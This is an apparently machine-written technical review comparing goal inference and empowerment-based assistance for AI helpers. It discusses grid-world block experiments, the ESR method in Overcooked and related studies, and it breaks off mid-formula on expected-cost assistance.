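# Empowerment bonuses as a fallback when an assistant is unsure of a person's goal

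## What are goal inference and empowerment, and why combine them?

An assistive agent is a machine or program that works alongside a person to make their task easier, such as a joystick-controlled robot arm, a partner in a video game or a program that completes code. It usually has to help without being certain of the person's goal, and researchers have developed two broad approaches to this problem. In goal inference, the assistant estimates the goal from the person's actions and then works towards it. In the other approach, the assistant tries to increase the person's empowerment by keeping as many outcomes as possible within their reach, without guessing the goal. A hybrid assistant would do both, giving an empowerment bonus a large weight while the goal is unclear and reducing that weight as the goal becomes clear. Researchers have mostly tested the two parts separately, and the hybrid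 is still largely a proposal.

*AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the difference between the two approaches with a toy example. A robot operates four doors, and a person wants to reach door C. A robot that infers goals mistakes the goal for door B and helps with that door. A robot that raises the person's empowerment opens both B and C. It has no reason to open A, which is too small for the person, or D, which leads to the same place as C. An outcome adds to empowerment only if the person can bring it about and it differs from the outcomes already available.

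Both approaches describe the world in terms of states, actions and reward. A state is a full description of one moment, such as where the person and the obstacles are. An action is anything the person or the assistant can do in one step, and each step leads to a new state, sometimes partly by chance. Reward is a number that measures how good a state or step is, and a reinforcement-learning agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible over time. In assistance, the reward that matters is the person's, which the assistant cannot observe. Many of the experiments simplify further by treating the goal as a single place to reach, such as a cell in a grid or a landing site.

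### Goal inference

The assistant begins with a goal set, which is the list of goals it will consider, and a prior, which gives each goal a probability before the person has done anything. The prior can be uniform or reflect some common sense. For instance, *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)* (2023) gives higher probability to goals that take less effort to reach.

The assistant also needs a model of how a person with a given goal would act. People do not always take the best step, so the usual choice is a noisily rational model, also called Boltzmann-rational, in which better actions are more probable but no action is impossible. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Legible Shared Autonomy*, write it in the standard form for a person steering a robot arm:

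P(a | s, g) = exp(β · R(a, s, g)) / Z

Here, a is the action, s the state and g the goal. R scores the action, in their case by how much closer it brings the arm to the goal, minus a penalty for effort. Z is the sum of the same exponential over all available actions, which makes the probabilities add to one. β sets how reliably the modelled person chooses good actions. At β = 0, every action is equally likely whatever the goal, and when β is large, the person almost always takes the best one.

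After each observed action, the assistant applies Bayes' rule. It multiplies the probability of each goal by the probability of the action under that goal, then rescales the products so that they sum to one. The result, called the goal posterior, serves as the prior for the next step.

For example, a person might be standing in the middle of a corridor, with a kitchen at the left end and a study at the right. The goal set contains these two rooms, each with a prior of 0.5. The person can step left, stand still or step right. A step towards the goal scores +1, standing still scores 0 and a step away scores −1. With β = 1, a person heading for the study steps right with probability 0.665, stands still with probability 0.245 and steps left with probability 0.090. For a person heading for the kitchen, the probabilities of stepping left and right are swapped.

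Now the person steps right. The study's weight becomes 0.5 × 0.665 = 0.333 and the kitchen's becomes 0.5 × 0.090 = 0.045. These rescale to probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12. A second step right raises the study's probability to 0.98. If the person stands still instead, the posterior does not change, because standing still is equally likely under both goals.

The 0.88 depends on the designer's assumptions as well as on the step. With a prior of 0.2 on the study, the same step gives only 0.65. With the even prior and β raised from 1 to 3, it gives 0.998. A designer who overestimates how reliably people act will therefore build an assistant that becomes sure too quickly. The Boltzmann model also assumes, as *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (2021) points out, that a person plans perfectly and errs only in carrying out the plan. It doesn't account for someone who plans badly or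 is mistaken about the goal itself.

A goal missing from the list does more damage. Suppose the person in the corridor wants a window seat just short of the study, and the seat is not on the list. The first step to the right still gives the study a posterior of 0.88, because rescaling divides all the probability among the listed goals. In *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks*, Fu, Xu and colleagues (2026) explain that the robot reasons only over its goal set, so the designer must first ensure that the true goal is in it. They work on shared autonomy, where a person and a machine jointly control one device, and they note that standard methods there fix the list before the interaction starts. In their system, a language model proposes new candidates as the scene changes, so "put food in the oven" can join the list once the oven is open. This makes an omission less likely, but still possible.

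When the list of possible goals is right, goal inference helps people. In *Goal Inference Improves Objective and Perceived Performance in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Liu, Hamrick and colleagues, 2016), participants worked with a virtual robot to clear small sets of tasks on a screen. One version of the robot predicted the person's next task from their movement and changed its own plan while the person was still on the way. Another waited until the person arrived before changing its plan, and a third kept to its original plan unless that plan became unworkable. Teams with the predictive robot finished sooner, and participants preferred it. Wrong predictions slowed teams down and lowered the robot's ratings, but did not eliminate its advantage.

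An assistant must also decide when to commit to a goal. If it waits until it is nearly certain, there may be little left to help with, but if it commits early, it may work towards the wrong goal and then have to undo what it did. *MindZero* (2026), which tests assistants in a block-building gridworld, describes the penalties for working towards the wrong goal as large.

### Empowerment

The term "empowerment" comes from work on artificial life. In *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* (2005), Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv looked for a single measure of how good a situation is for any organism or robot, whatever its task. They noticed that money, high status in a group of chimpanzees and mobility in the board game Othello (the number of moves open to a player) all let their holder do many different things later. Their rule of thumb was "everything else being equal, keep your options open".

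To turn this into a number they borrowed from the theory of communication. Treat the choice of an action as a message and the state that follows as the signal that arrives. If different actions reliably lead to different states, a lot of information gets through. If every action leads to the same state, none does. Empowerment is the capacity of this channel, the largest amount of information it can carry:

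E(s) = max I(A; S′ | s)

A is the action, or a sequence of actions, S′ is the state afterwards, and the maximum is taken over all possible ways of choosing A. The mutual information I, measured in bits, is the uncertainty about S′ before one knows the action, minus the uncertainty that remains once one knows it. The formula includes no goal, and because it takes the maximum, it also ignores how the person really behaves. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) describes the maximising behaviour as a device for scoring the state, not a model of what the human will do.

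In a deterministic world, where each action has exactly one result, the empowerment formula reduces to the base-2 logarithm of the number of reachable states. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) derive this in *Empowerment*, an introduction to the field. Once the action is known, the next state is certain, so the subtracted term is zero. The other term is largest when every reachable state is equally likely, and it then equals that logarithm.

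Consider a person in a grid who can move north, south, east or west or stay put, and who remains in place after walking into a wall. The person has five actions in every position, but the number of different results varies:

| Position | Different outcomes after one step | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Open cell | 5 | log2 5 = 2.32 bits |
| Beside one wall | 4 | log2 4 = 2 bits |
| Corner | 3 | log2 3 = 1.58 bits |
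| Dead end | 2 | log2 2 = 1 bit |
| Walls on all four sides | 1 | log2 1 = 0 bits |

On an open grid, a person can reach 2n² + 2n + 1 cells in n steps, which is 13 cells for two steps and 61 for five. Empowerment here is the base-2 logarithm of that count, so five steps give 5.93 bits, and an extra outcome adds the most when a person has few. Going from one outcome to two adds one bit, while going from 61 to 62 adds about 0.02. An assistant with an empowerment bonus therefore has its strongest incentive to act when the person is trapped or nearly trapped.

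The count depends on what the designer includes in the state. Klyubin and colleagues placed a box in the open grid and computed five-step empowerment around it. A fixed box lowered the figure slightly, to 5.86 bits at worst, because it stood in the way. A movable box raised it to as much as 7.79 bits, because each final position of the box counted as a separate outcome. When the agent could not sense the box's position, the movable box made no difference. *Empowerment*, their other paper of that year, gives an everyday example in which turning a page with the left hand counts as a different act from turning it with the right only if one senses one's hands as well as the page. A designer who leaves goals out of an assistant therefore still has to decide which differences between states matter.

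Empowerment falls when the outcomes of actions are partly random. Suppose a joystick has only two positions, left and right, and sends the device the wrong way one time in ten. A perfect joystick would give its user 1 bit of empowerment per push, and this one gives 0.53 bits. If it errs half the time, it gives zero, because the push no longer affects where the device goes.

Because the definition takes a maximum, it counts all the influence a person could have, even if they never use it. Effective empowerment, the version in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024), drops the maximum and measures how much the person's actions shape future states given how the person and the assistant actually behave.

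### From a robot's own options to a person's

In early work, an agent raised its own empowerment. *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics* (Salge and Polani, 2017) proposed that a robot should also act to raise the empowerment of the human beside it. In one simulation, a person cannot cross a laser beam that does not harm the robot. The person's empowerment is highest when the robot blocks the beam so that the person can pass, and low when the robot stands right next to the person and gets in the way. The robot has an incentive to block the beam only when the person is close enough to pass through. It therefore does something useful without estimating whether the person wants to go that way. Salge and Polani treated safety and compliance as secondary to the robot's main mission, so empowerment supplemented another objective and was not a complete guide to behaviour.

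Du and colleagues applied the idea to assistance by adding human empowerment to the reward of a learning assistant. They compared this with goal inference in simulation and tried a simplified version with human players. Goal inference did better when the goal set was small and correct. Empowerment succeeded more often when the set was large or wrong, though people then took longer to reach their goals. The proposal for a hybrid comes from this comparison. Du and colleagues observed that switching to empowerment would have freed the person in the trials where goal inference failed. They named the combination of "goal-agnostic and goal-oriented assistance" as future work but did not say how it should work.

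Goal inference gives the assistant a direction, but it needs a correct list of possible goals, a fair model of the person and enough observed actions to tell the goals apart. Empowerment needs none of these, though it does require knowing what the person can do and what would follow. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) presents as its main merit that the assistant can take actions useful to most people without trying to work out what this person wants. Once the goal is clear, however, empowerment wastes effort on keeping other options open. The two methods therefore seem complementary, and the posterior over goals looks like a natural signal for when to switch from empowerment to goal inference, since it is flat early on and sharpens as evidence arrives.

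That signal is reliable only if the posterior stays flat until the assistant knows the goal. In the corridor, the person who wanted the window seat took one step and the posterior for the study rose to 0.88, so a bonus tied to that number would already have been fading.

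## How did the two methods compare when blocks trapped a person in a grid?

In 2020, Du and colleagues directly compared goal inference and empowerment on the same task in a small simulated grid. A simulated person wants to reach one cell, but blocks too heavy for them to move stand in the way. The assistant can move a block into any adjacent open space. It can see where the person and the blocks are, but not which cell is the goal.

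The person walks greedily, so each step takes them closer to the goal, and if the goal lies under a block they wait beside it. Du and colleagues tried a variety of starting layouts and reported two in detail. In the corner layout, two blocks shut the person into a corner. In the centre layout, four blocks surround the person, one on each side. The researchers chose these layouts because a corner has the lowest empowerment in the grid and the centre the highest, and because a trapped person needs help most. They ran 100 trials with randomly placed goals and counted a trial as a failure if the person had not reached the goal after 1,000 steps.

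The goal-inference assistant updated a posterior over goals after each of the person's actions. Its goal set was either two cells including the true goal, two cells excluding it, or every cell in the grid. The empowerment assistant had no goal set. It scored each state by estimating the deterministic form of empowerment. To do this, it sampled 1,000 trajectories from the state, counted the distinct final positions of the person and the blocks, and took the logarithm of that count. Its only assumption about the person's behaviour was that they could step into any free neighbouring cell.

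Du and colleagues also tested the variance proxy, which approximates empowerment with less computation, and an oracle assistant that knows the person's goal. The mean step counts include only successful trials.

| Assistant | Corner: success | Corner: mean steps | Centre: success | Centre: mean steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal inference, two candidates including the true goal | 100% | 4.35 | 100% | 2.57 |
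| Goal inference, two candidates, true goal missing | 92% | 4.51 | 55% | 3.3 |
| Goal inference, every cell a candidate | 90% | 4.35 | 50% | 2.27 |
| Empowerment | 100% | 5.24 | 100% | 4.8 |
| Variance proxy | 99% | 8.79 | 100% | 6.71 |
| Oracle | 100% | 4.1 | 100% | 1.91 |

Goal inference worked better when its list of possible goals was short and correct. It never failed, and in the centre it took little more than half as many steps as empowerment. In the corner it was faster by less than one step. The empowerment assistant was probably slower because any exit raises the person's empowerment, so it did not favour the side that faced the goal. A greedy walker does not benefit from an exit that leads away from the goal.

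Goal inference failed in about half of the centre trials when the list of possible goals left out the true goal or included every cell. The gap between 55% and 50% means little, since with 100 trials each figure has a margin of error of about ten points. The loss was much smaller in the corner layout, which may be because the goals were farther from the person. The oracle's averages imply that goals were about four steps away in the corner layout and about two in the centre layout. A block moved out of the person's way lands close to them, so in the centre layout it also tends to land near the goals.

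The step counts make goal inference look better than it was because they leave out the failures. With every cell a candidate goal, it failed in half the trials in the centre but averaged 2.27 steps in the rest, fewer than the 2.57 it needed with a correct list of two. Counting each failure as the full 1,000 steps would raise the average to about 501, but that figure depends mostly on where Du and colleagues set the cut-off. A more useful figure is the number of steps a failure must count as before empowerment has the lower average. Against goal inference with the true goal missing from its list, that number is about seven in the centre and fourteen in the corner.

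### How the assistant blocked the goal

The failures all occurred because the assistant moved a block onto the true goal. For example, suppose a person in the centre layout wants the cell two places to their right, just beyond the right-hand block, but the assistant believes the goal is the cell diagonally up and to the right. To open a route to that cell, it pushes the right-hand block one place further right, onto the true goal. The person steps into the gap, next to the goal, but the block covers it. No free cell is closer, so they wait. The assistant sees no movement that would change its belief about the goal, and the route to its guessed goal is already open, so it leaves the block there until the trial times out.

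Du, Tiomkin and colleagues explain on their project page that the empowerment assistant avoids blocking the person because that would reduce their empowerment. In the one-step figures for a walled grid, a single block beside a person on open ground lowers their empowerment by about 0.32 bits, so the assistant gains by moving it away.

The empowerment measure doesn't take the person's goal into account, so a block that covers the goal while the person is far away may reduce their empowerment little or not at all. Once the person walks up to the block, it limits their movement and the assistant has a reason to move it. Du and colleagues based their suggestion of a hybrid on this effect, but they did not test it.

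Their account of the deadlock also assumes that a waiting person provides no information, but whether that is true depends on the assistant's model of the person. In the corridor with a kitchen on the left and a study on the right, with the same scores and β = 1, a block immediately to the person's right means they can only stand still or step left. They stand still with probability 0.27 if they want the kitchen and 0.73 if they want the study. Three waits in a row raise the assistant's probability that the person wants the study from 0.5 to 0.95.

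If an assistant had every cell on its list of possible goals and treated the person's waiting as evidence, it would come to suspect the cell under the block. The assistant in the experiment either did not make this inference or did not act on it, so some of its failures with the full list may come from a crude model of the person. A better model would not help in the same way when the true goal is missing from the list.

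In a hybrid assistant, weighting the empowerment bonus by how spread out the posterior is would address the failure with every cell a candidate, but not the failure with two wrong candidates. The centre results were almost the same, at 50% and 55% respectively. When every cell is a candidate, the posterior starts out spread over the whole grid, so the bonus would have a large weight during the assistant's first moves. If there are two candidates and both are wrong, the posterior can settle on one of them, and the bonus would fade when the person needs it.

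### How did the baseline choose its moves?

An assistant also needs a rule for turning its posterior over goals into an action. Du and colleagues do not say which rule their assistant used. It might have treated the most likely goal as certain, or chosen the move with the best average result over all the candidate goals.

The difference matters when a move helps with one goal and harms another. Suppose the posterior gives cell A a probability of 0.4 and cell B 0.35, and the quickest way to clear a path to A is to push a block onto B. An assistant that acts on the most likely goal pushes it there, because it ignores B. An assistant that averages over the goals accounts for the 35% chance that this would block the person's goal, and looks for somewhere else to put the block.

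If the baseline acted on the likeliest goal, its 50% success rate when every cell was a candidate could be largely due to committing too early, and more careful planning might close much of the gap without any empowerment term. If it averaged over the candidate goals, the result is stronger evidence for empowerment, because an assistant that hedged between goals still locked people out. The result when the true goal was missing from the list depends less on which rule the baseline used, because neither gives any weight to keeping an unlisted cell clear.

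There is a weak hint that the assistant kept both candidate goals clear in the trials where the list was short and correct. The person begins walled in, so the assistant may have had to move its first block before it had any evidence of their goal. If it had picked one of the two candidates, it would have started with the wrong one about half the time. Pursuing a wrong goal failed in 45% of the centre trials with the true goal missing, so we would expect some failures here too, but there were none. However, the person's attempts to move may have shown which goal they wanted before any block moved, or the assistant may have recovered from its early mistakes.

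When Du and colleagues submitted their paper to NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, one of the four reviewers asked how the baseline maintained and updated its probabilities. The revised paper, which the conference accepted, still describes this in a single sentence. Another reviewer could not tell what role reinforcement learning played in the grid, so it is unclear whether the assistants planned several moves ahead or chose the best move one at a time. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, which later reused the baseline, adds only that the baseline assumes access to a world model, a way to predict what each action will do.

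### The variance proxy

Counting final positions works in a grid, but in a continuous space almost every simulated trajectory ends somewhere slightly different, so the count is uninformative. Exact empowerment is also slow to compute. Du and colleagues wanted a bonus fast enough to use while a copilot trained alongside a human player, so they replaced the count with a measure of how spread out the final positions were.

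The procedure takes random actions from the current state for a fixed number of steps, records the final state, and repeats this many times from the same starting state. It then puts the numbers describing all the final states into one list and computes the variance of that list. This variance replaces empowerment in the assistant's reward, so the assistant favours states from which random actions lead to widely scattered results.

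Having more options doesn't always mean that the outcomes are more spread out. For example, if a person on a line takes random walks that end at position 0 or position 10, equally often, the variance is 25 and the two outcomes give 1 bit of empowerment. If a second person's walks end at each of the positions 1 to 8 equally often, the eight outcomes give 3 bits, but the variance is only 5.25. The proxy therefore ranks the first person's situation higher, even though the second person has more empowerment.

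The proxy also does not separate a person's influence from chance, because the variance leaves out the term that empowerment subtracts for randomness. If a person pushes a two-way joystick at random, the device goes left half the time and right half the time, whether the joystick works perfectly or errs half the time. The variance is the same in both cases, although only the perfect joystick gives its user any empowerment.

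A reviewer of Du and colleagues' paper raised this problem using the example of a wheelchair that tries to empower its occupant. The proxy could score jaywalking higher than using a pedestrian crossing, because jaywalking has many possible outcomes, while using the crossing almost always ends with the occupant on the other side of the street. In the revised paper, Du and colleagues accept that the proxy assumes the noise is the same size everywhere and the signal is strong relative to it.

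The same reviewer suggested running the proxy in the grid, and later called the result convincing. The success rates support that view, as the proxy failed only once in 200 trials, when the assistant blocked the goal much as the goal-inference assistant had. But the person took 68% more steps than with sampled empowerment in the corner and 40% more in the centre. Du and colleagues also compared the proxy with known empowerment values for a pendulum. Both the proxy and the known values were highest with the pendulum upright and comparatively low in states where it lacked the energy to swing over the top.

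This check matters because the human study, in which people landed a simulated spacecraft, used the variance proxy throughout. Another reviewer objected that the paper treated the two measures as one method when drawing conclusions. The objection is fair, because the perfect record in the grid came from the sampled count of states, which the human study didn't use.

### Does the grid favour empowerment?

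A third reviewer pointed out that in both of Du and colleagues' test environments, having more reachable states directly improved the chance of reaching the goal. This is the most serious limit on the comparison. The person's goal is always a cell, so an assistant that makes more cells reachable is already providing most of the help the person needs. The grid also has no hazards that an extra exit could expose the person to. The reviewer asked about environments with hazards or obstacles, which might be harder, but the revised paper did not add one.

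The deadlock also lasts unusually long because the person is simulated. A real person who found a block on their destination would probably point at it, push it or walk round it, and the assistant could learn from any of these. The 45% and 50% failure rates in the centre are therefore poor estimates of how often goal inference would fail with people. They do show that an assistant can make a reachable goal unreachable while trying to help, and that an assistant that doesn't guess the goal can avoid doing so.

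The meta-review of Du and colleagues' paper recommended acceptance but called the domains "simplistic". In 2024, *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* made the grid harder by adding versions with five, seven and ten blocks. The person still had to reach a cell, so extra freedom of movement remained closely tied to success.

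## What happened in larger grids and in a cooking game?

The extra blocks tested a new way of estimating empowerment, called Empowerment via Successor Representations (ESR). Myers, Ellis and colleagues introduced it in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* so that an assistant could raise a person's empowerment in settings too complex for the random simulations of Du and colleagues. They tried ESR in the grid and then in Overcooked, a two-player cooking game. ESR outperformed the older empowerment method and an assistant that inferred the person's reward. The other two methods sometimes did worse than an assistant that moved at random.

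### Measuring influence with two predictions

ESR rewards the assistant for the person's effective empowerment, the influence their actions actually have. It compares two predictions of a future state, one that takes account of what the person has just done and one that leaves it out. The more the person's action improves the prediction, the more influence the person has. The reward for one step is:

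r = log [ P(s⁺ | s, a, h) / P(s⁺ | s, a) ]

s is the current state, a is the assistant's action, h is the person's action and s⁺ is a future state. The method randomly picks how many steps ahead s⁺ is, with nearer steps more likely. Averaged over many steps, r is the mutual information between the person's action and the future state.

For example, suppose a person stands between two rooms and turns left or right equally often. If the way is clear, a right turn leads to the right-hand room nine times in ten, and a left turn leads there one time in ten. Without knowing which way the person turned, the chance of finding them in the right-hand room is 0.5. When they turn right and reach that room, the assistant's bonus is log2(0.9/0.5), or 0.85 bits. When they turn right but end up in the left-hand room, the bonus is -2.32 bits. The average is 0.53 bits, the same as for the joystick that errs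 one time in ten. If a block shuts the person in, knowing which way they turned doesn't help predict where they end up, so the bonus is zero and the assistant has a reason to move the block.

The reward also depends on the person's habits. If they turn right nine times in ten, an observer can usually guess the outcome without seeing the turn, and the average falls to 0.21 bits. If they always turn right, the average is zero. Ordinary empowerment, which ignores habits, would stay at 0.53 bits.

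In the theoretical part of their paper, Myers and colleagues define effective empowerment given everything the person has done so far. Under that definition, a person becomes predictable once their past moves reveal their goal. In a hybrid, the bonus therefore shrinks as the goal becomes clear, even if the mixing weight stays the same. Myers and colleagues did not test this. The assistant they trained used only the current state, which would weaken the effect wherever people with different goals pass through the same place.

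### How ESR learns the predictions

ESR trains neural networks to produce three lists of numbers, called representations, instead of calculating a probability for every possible future. The first list describes the current state with the person's and the assistant's actions, the second describes the current state with only the assistant's action, and the third describes a future state. To score how well the present matches a future, ESR multiplies one of the first two lists by the third, entry by entry, and adds up the results.

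Contrastive learning trains the networks on batches of recorded moments, each paired with a state that followed it. Training adjusts the networks' parameters so that each moment scores highly with its own future and poorly with the futures of other moments. After enough training, a score approximates the logarithm of how much more likely that future is after that moment than in general. Subtracting the score computed without the person's action from the score computed with it gives the reward r, apart from a constant that doesn't affect which behaviour is best. A standard reinforcement-learning algorithm then trains the assistant to maximise this reward over time.

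Random simulations become less useful as the task gets longer. A player in Overcooked has six actions, so there are about 60 million ten-action sequences. Making a soup takes a long and fairly specific sequence, which random actions will almost never produce, so the older method would mostly measure how far the player wanders. ESR learns from games in which the person is cooking, and what its networks learn about one state carries over to similar ones. It also doesn't need a simulator that can restart from any state.

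However, the assistant has to see the person's actions and learn by trial and error alongside them. Each training run took roughly five to ten hours on a graphics processor. That is practical with a simulated person, but a real person would have to work with an untrained assistant for a long time. A hybrid that relies on the bonus in its first minutes with someone new would need networks already trained on other people.

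### More blocks in the grid

Myers and colleagues compared five assistants in grids with two, five, seven and ten blocks. Ten blocks fill two-fifths of the five-by-five grid shown in the paper. The assistants were ESR, the older empowerment method, the goal-inference assistant from the original two-block test, a reward-inference assistant and one that moved at random. They trained ESR 20 times and plotted its reward during training.

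With two blocks, ESR learned more slowly than the older empowerment method but ended up performing about as well. In the harder grids, ESR earned significantly more reward, while the older method did worse than random moves. Goal inference and reward inference also failed in every grid except the easiest.

The older empowerment method's failure is surprising, because it had a perfect record with two blocks. That record came from counting distinct final positions, but Myers and colleagues describe the older method as measuring the variance of final states. They therefore probably tested the variance proxy, which might work poorly with many blocks. If the proxy includes the blocks' coordinates, then with ten blocks, 20 of the 22 numbers describing each final state are block coordinates and only two give the person's position. An assistant could then raise the variance by spreading the blocks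 towards the edges, whether or not this helped the person.

As before, goal inference may have failed because the assistant pushed a block onto the true goal, which it has more chances to do when there are more blocks to move. The plots show rewards but not how often this happened. The goal-inference assistant also had a world model, which ESR lacked, so missing information about the grid doesn't explain the gap.

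ESR also performed worse when its networks did not receive the assistant's own action as input, and the drop was largest in the crowded grids. An assistant that took whichever step raised empowerment most at that moment did far worse than one that planned for later empowerment. A designer who adds a one-step bonus to each action could therefore lose much of the benefit.

### The Overcooked results

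In Overcooked, two players put onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook and carry it to a serving station. *Partner-Aware Hierarchical Skill Discovery for Robust Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) describes the standard version, in which each delivered soup earns the team 20 points and both players can see the whole kitchen.

Myers and colleagues used three kitchen layouts. In Cramped Room, the players share a small space and easily get in each other's way. In Coordination Ring, they move around a ring-shaped kitchen. In Asymmetric Advantages, each player has a separate side, with the ingredients and the serving station at different distances. The "person" was a policy imitating human play that Laidlaw and Dragan had used in earlier research.

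| Assistant | Asymmetric Advantages | Coordination Ring | Cramped Room |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESR | 72.0 ± 5.4 | 8.4 ± 0.7 | 91.3 ± 4.1 |
| Reward inference | 60.3 ± 0.3 | 6.0 ± 0.2 | 39.2 ± 0.4 |
| Older empowerment method | 36.7 ± 1.7 | 5.7 ± 0.9 | 5.1 ± 1.3 |
| Random moves | 59.4 | 6.0 | 69.3 |

ESR had the highest score in every layout, beating random moves by 21% in Asymmetric Advantages, 40% in Coordination Ring and 32% in Cramped Room. The gain in Coordination Ring is small in absolute terms, since each soup is worth 20 points and even ESR's team averaged less than one soup every two games.

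In all three layouts, the gap between the two empowerment methods was larger than the gap between ESR and reward inference. In Cramped Room, ESR's score was almost 18 times the older method's. Someone who had tried only the older method would have concluded that reward inference was better than empowerment, at least in Cramped Room and Asymmetric Advantages. How an assistant estimates empowerment therefore matters at least as much as the decision to use it. Part of the gap between the two empowerment methods may also come from the switch to effective empowerment as the objective.

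In one recorded game in Coordination Ring, the ESR assistant waited for the person to put an onion in an empty pot, then added one to the same pot. Another pot was nearly full, and filling that one might have produced a soup sooner. Myers and colleagues present this as the assistant following the person's lead. The game also shows that ESR doesn't ignore goals entirely, because it learns from many games with the same partner and so its estimate of influence reflects what that partner usually does.

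### Why did random moves score so well?

The random assistant's team scored 69 points in Cramped Room, or about three and a half soups, and the person probably did most of the work. Biswas, Palod and colleagues (2025) point out in *Who is Helping Whom?* that one Overcooked player can often do the whole job while the other stands idle. They paired leading AI players with people and counted how often one player's action made the other's possible, such as leaving an onion on the counter for the other to put in the soup. Such cases were consistently rare, and a high score didn't reliably mean the players had cooperated.

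The Overcooked results don't include a score for the person playing alone, so we can't tell whether random moves helped or hindered. *MindZero* deals with this problem in its own grid by measuring how much the helper speeds the person up. A kitchen where neither player can make a soup alone, such as the standard layout Forced Coordination, would also be more informative, because random moves should score close to zero there.

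An assistant that moves at random also rarely blocks anything for long. In Cramped Room, an assistant that stops in front of the pot or the serving station can halt the cooking. A real person would wait, go round it or complain, but a policy that imitates recorded moves may keep walking into it. Blocking could explain why the older empowerment method scored 5 points there, about one soup every four games. It is a less convincing explanation for Asymmetric Advantages, where the players have separate sides and the older method still scored 38% below random moves.

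### How strong was the reward-inference baseline?

Reward inference in this study uses IQ-Learn, which learns from someone's behaviour how much future reward each action seems to lead to, then works back to the reward for a single step. This produces one estimated reward function. It doesn't produce a posterior over candidate goals, which a hybrid would need to set its mixing weight.

This baseline seems to have learned little. In two layouts, it scored within one point of random moves, and its score varied very little between training runs. In Cramped Room, it scored 43% below random moves. This may be because a reward learned from the person's movements is higher when the assistant stands where the person usually stands. In a small kitchen, an assistant pursuing this reward would compete with the person for the same spot by the pot.

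Overcooked should have been an easy case for goal inference, because the person always wants to deliver soup. The comparison did not include an assistant trained on the game's actual score, which would have shown how much having the correct goal helps. The results therefore show that ESR beat one way of inferring rewards, but they provide little evidence about how it would compare with a well-built goal-inference assistant. Myers and colleagues did not test a hybrid of ESR and goal inference or run any trials with real people.

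### Newer studies of cooking and grids

More recent research has produced much stronger cooking partners. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) gave AI coding agents the rules of a newer version of Overcooked and had them write programs to play it. They then paired programs from separate runs, so each played with an unfamiliar partner. In one layout, where partners have to settle on a convention during the game, the programs averaged between 155 and 172 points, compared with between −81 and 6 for earlier methods. They also beat the earlier methods in the other five layouts. An assistant like this would be a far stronger baseline for testing ESR than those used in 2024. However, the agents knew the objective from the start, so the results don't show how well they would help someone whose goal they had to work out.

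Predicting what a partner will do next also seems to help with real people. In *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner*, Yang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) trained an assistant to estimate where an out-of-sight partner was and what they were likely to do. In an Overcooked kitchen with a restricted view, it scored 402 points, against 350 and 326 for two other methods. When 66 people played a related cooking game with all three assistants, they scored highest with the predictive one and most often ranked it first. Here too, the assistant already knew the team's goal.

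A kitchen with many recipes comes closer to the uncertainty that a hybrid is meant to handle. In *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition*, Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2026) had a robot help prepare one of up to 30 meals without knowing which one the person had in mind. Many recipes start the same way, as pancakes and muffins do with mixing batter, so the posterior can stay flat for some time. The robot steers the work towards points where people making different meals would do different things next. It identified the meal earlier and more accurately than two other goal-inference methods, one of which took many wrong steps while gathering information. Designers could therefore have an assistant act to make the goal clear sooner, instead of keeping options open. The study didn't test an empowerment assistant, which would have been a useful comparison.

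None of these cooking studies compares goal-based help with empowerment, but Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) compared them in a newer grid study, *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*. They trained both kinds of assistant in 400 random five-by-five layouts and recorded how often each reduced the empowerment of a bystander, someone the assistant is not assigned to help. The empowerment assistant did so less often in all four versions of the task, but the difference was statistically significant only in the two where the assistant could move blocks from a distance. These rates don't show which assistant was more useful to the person it was helping.

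### What if the assistant doesn't know what the person can do?

An empowerment assistant has to know what the person can do, because clearing a path to a knife gives no new options to someone who can't use one. In *Partner Capability Estimation for Task-Agnostic Adaptation in Ad-Hoc Teamwork*, Tisnikar, Swieczkowska and colleagues (2026) studied how an assistant that already knows the goal could learn its partner's abilities.

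The paper's version of Overcooked has three kitchens, three recipes and a list of ten abilities, such as chopping, delivering and handling tomatoes. The assistant starts with many possible combinations of abilities. It simulates how the team would carry out the task with each combination, and keeps those that produce behaviour close to what it saw. It then estimates each ability from how often that ability appears in the combinations it kept.

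With simulated partners, the assistant was wrong about roughly two of the ten abilities after five tasks. It assigned its partner fewer impossible jobs, but for two of the three types of partner it needed correcting about as often as before. There are usually several equally good ways to divide the work in a kitchen, and the assistant can't tell which one a person will choose just from knowing what they can do. An empowerment bonus has the same limitation, because it can keep all of these options open without helping the assistant coordinate with the person's choice.

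People's abilities were harder to infer than those of simulated partners. Tisnikar and colleagues recorded 225 games by 15 participants, each of whom played under three restrictions on the player's abilities. The original method compared each game with a single simulated plan and got 49%, 75% and 46% of the abilities wrong under the three restrictions. Random guessing would average 50%. A revised method, which accepted a combination of abilities if any of several varied plans matched the person's behaviour, reduced the errors to 29%, 39% and 27%.

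Even these lower error rates may be too high for the estimates to be useful. In a third of the games, the person could not handle any of the three vegetables, so an assistant that assumed they could do everything would be wrong about three of the ten abilities, or 30%. The revised method's error in those games was 29%. In another third, the person could not handle either of the two plates or deliver dishes, so the same assumption would again be wrong about 30% of the abilities, and the revised method's error was 27%. The researchers made these estimates afterward, from recordings of people playing with an assistant that did not adapt, so the study did not test whether the estimates would have led to better help.

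## Does an assistant that already plans for several goals need the bonus?

An assistant that averages over all the goals a person might have, weighted by their probability, already avoids actions that would ruin a likely goal, so an empowerment bonus for keeping options open may be redundant. The argument for a hybrid assumes that an assistant without the bonus would commit to one goal too soon, which is true of an assistant that acts only on its most likely guess.

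The averaging rule, expected-cost assistance, chooses the action with the lowest average cost over the candidate goals:

a* = argmin_a Σ_g b(g) · Q_g(s, a)

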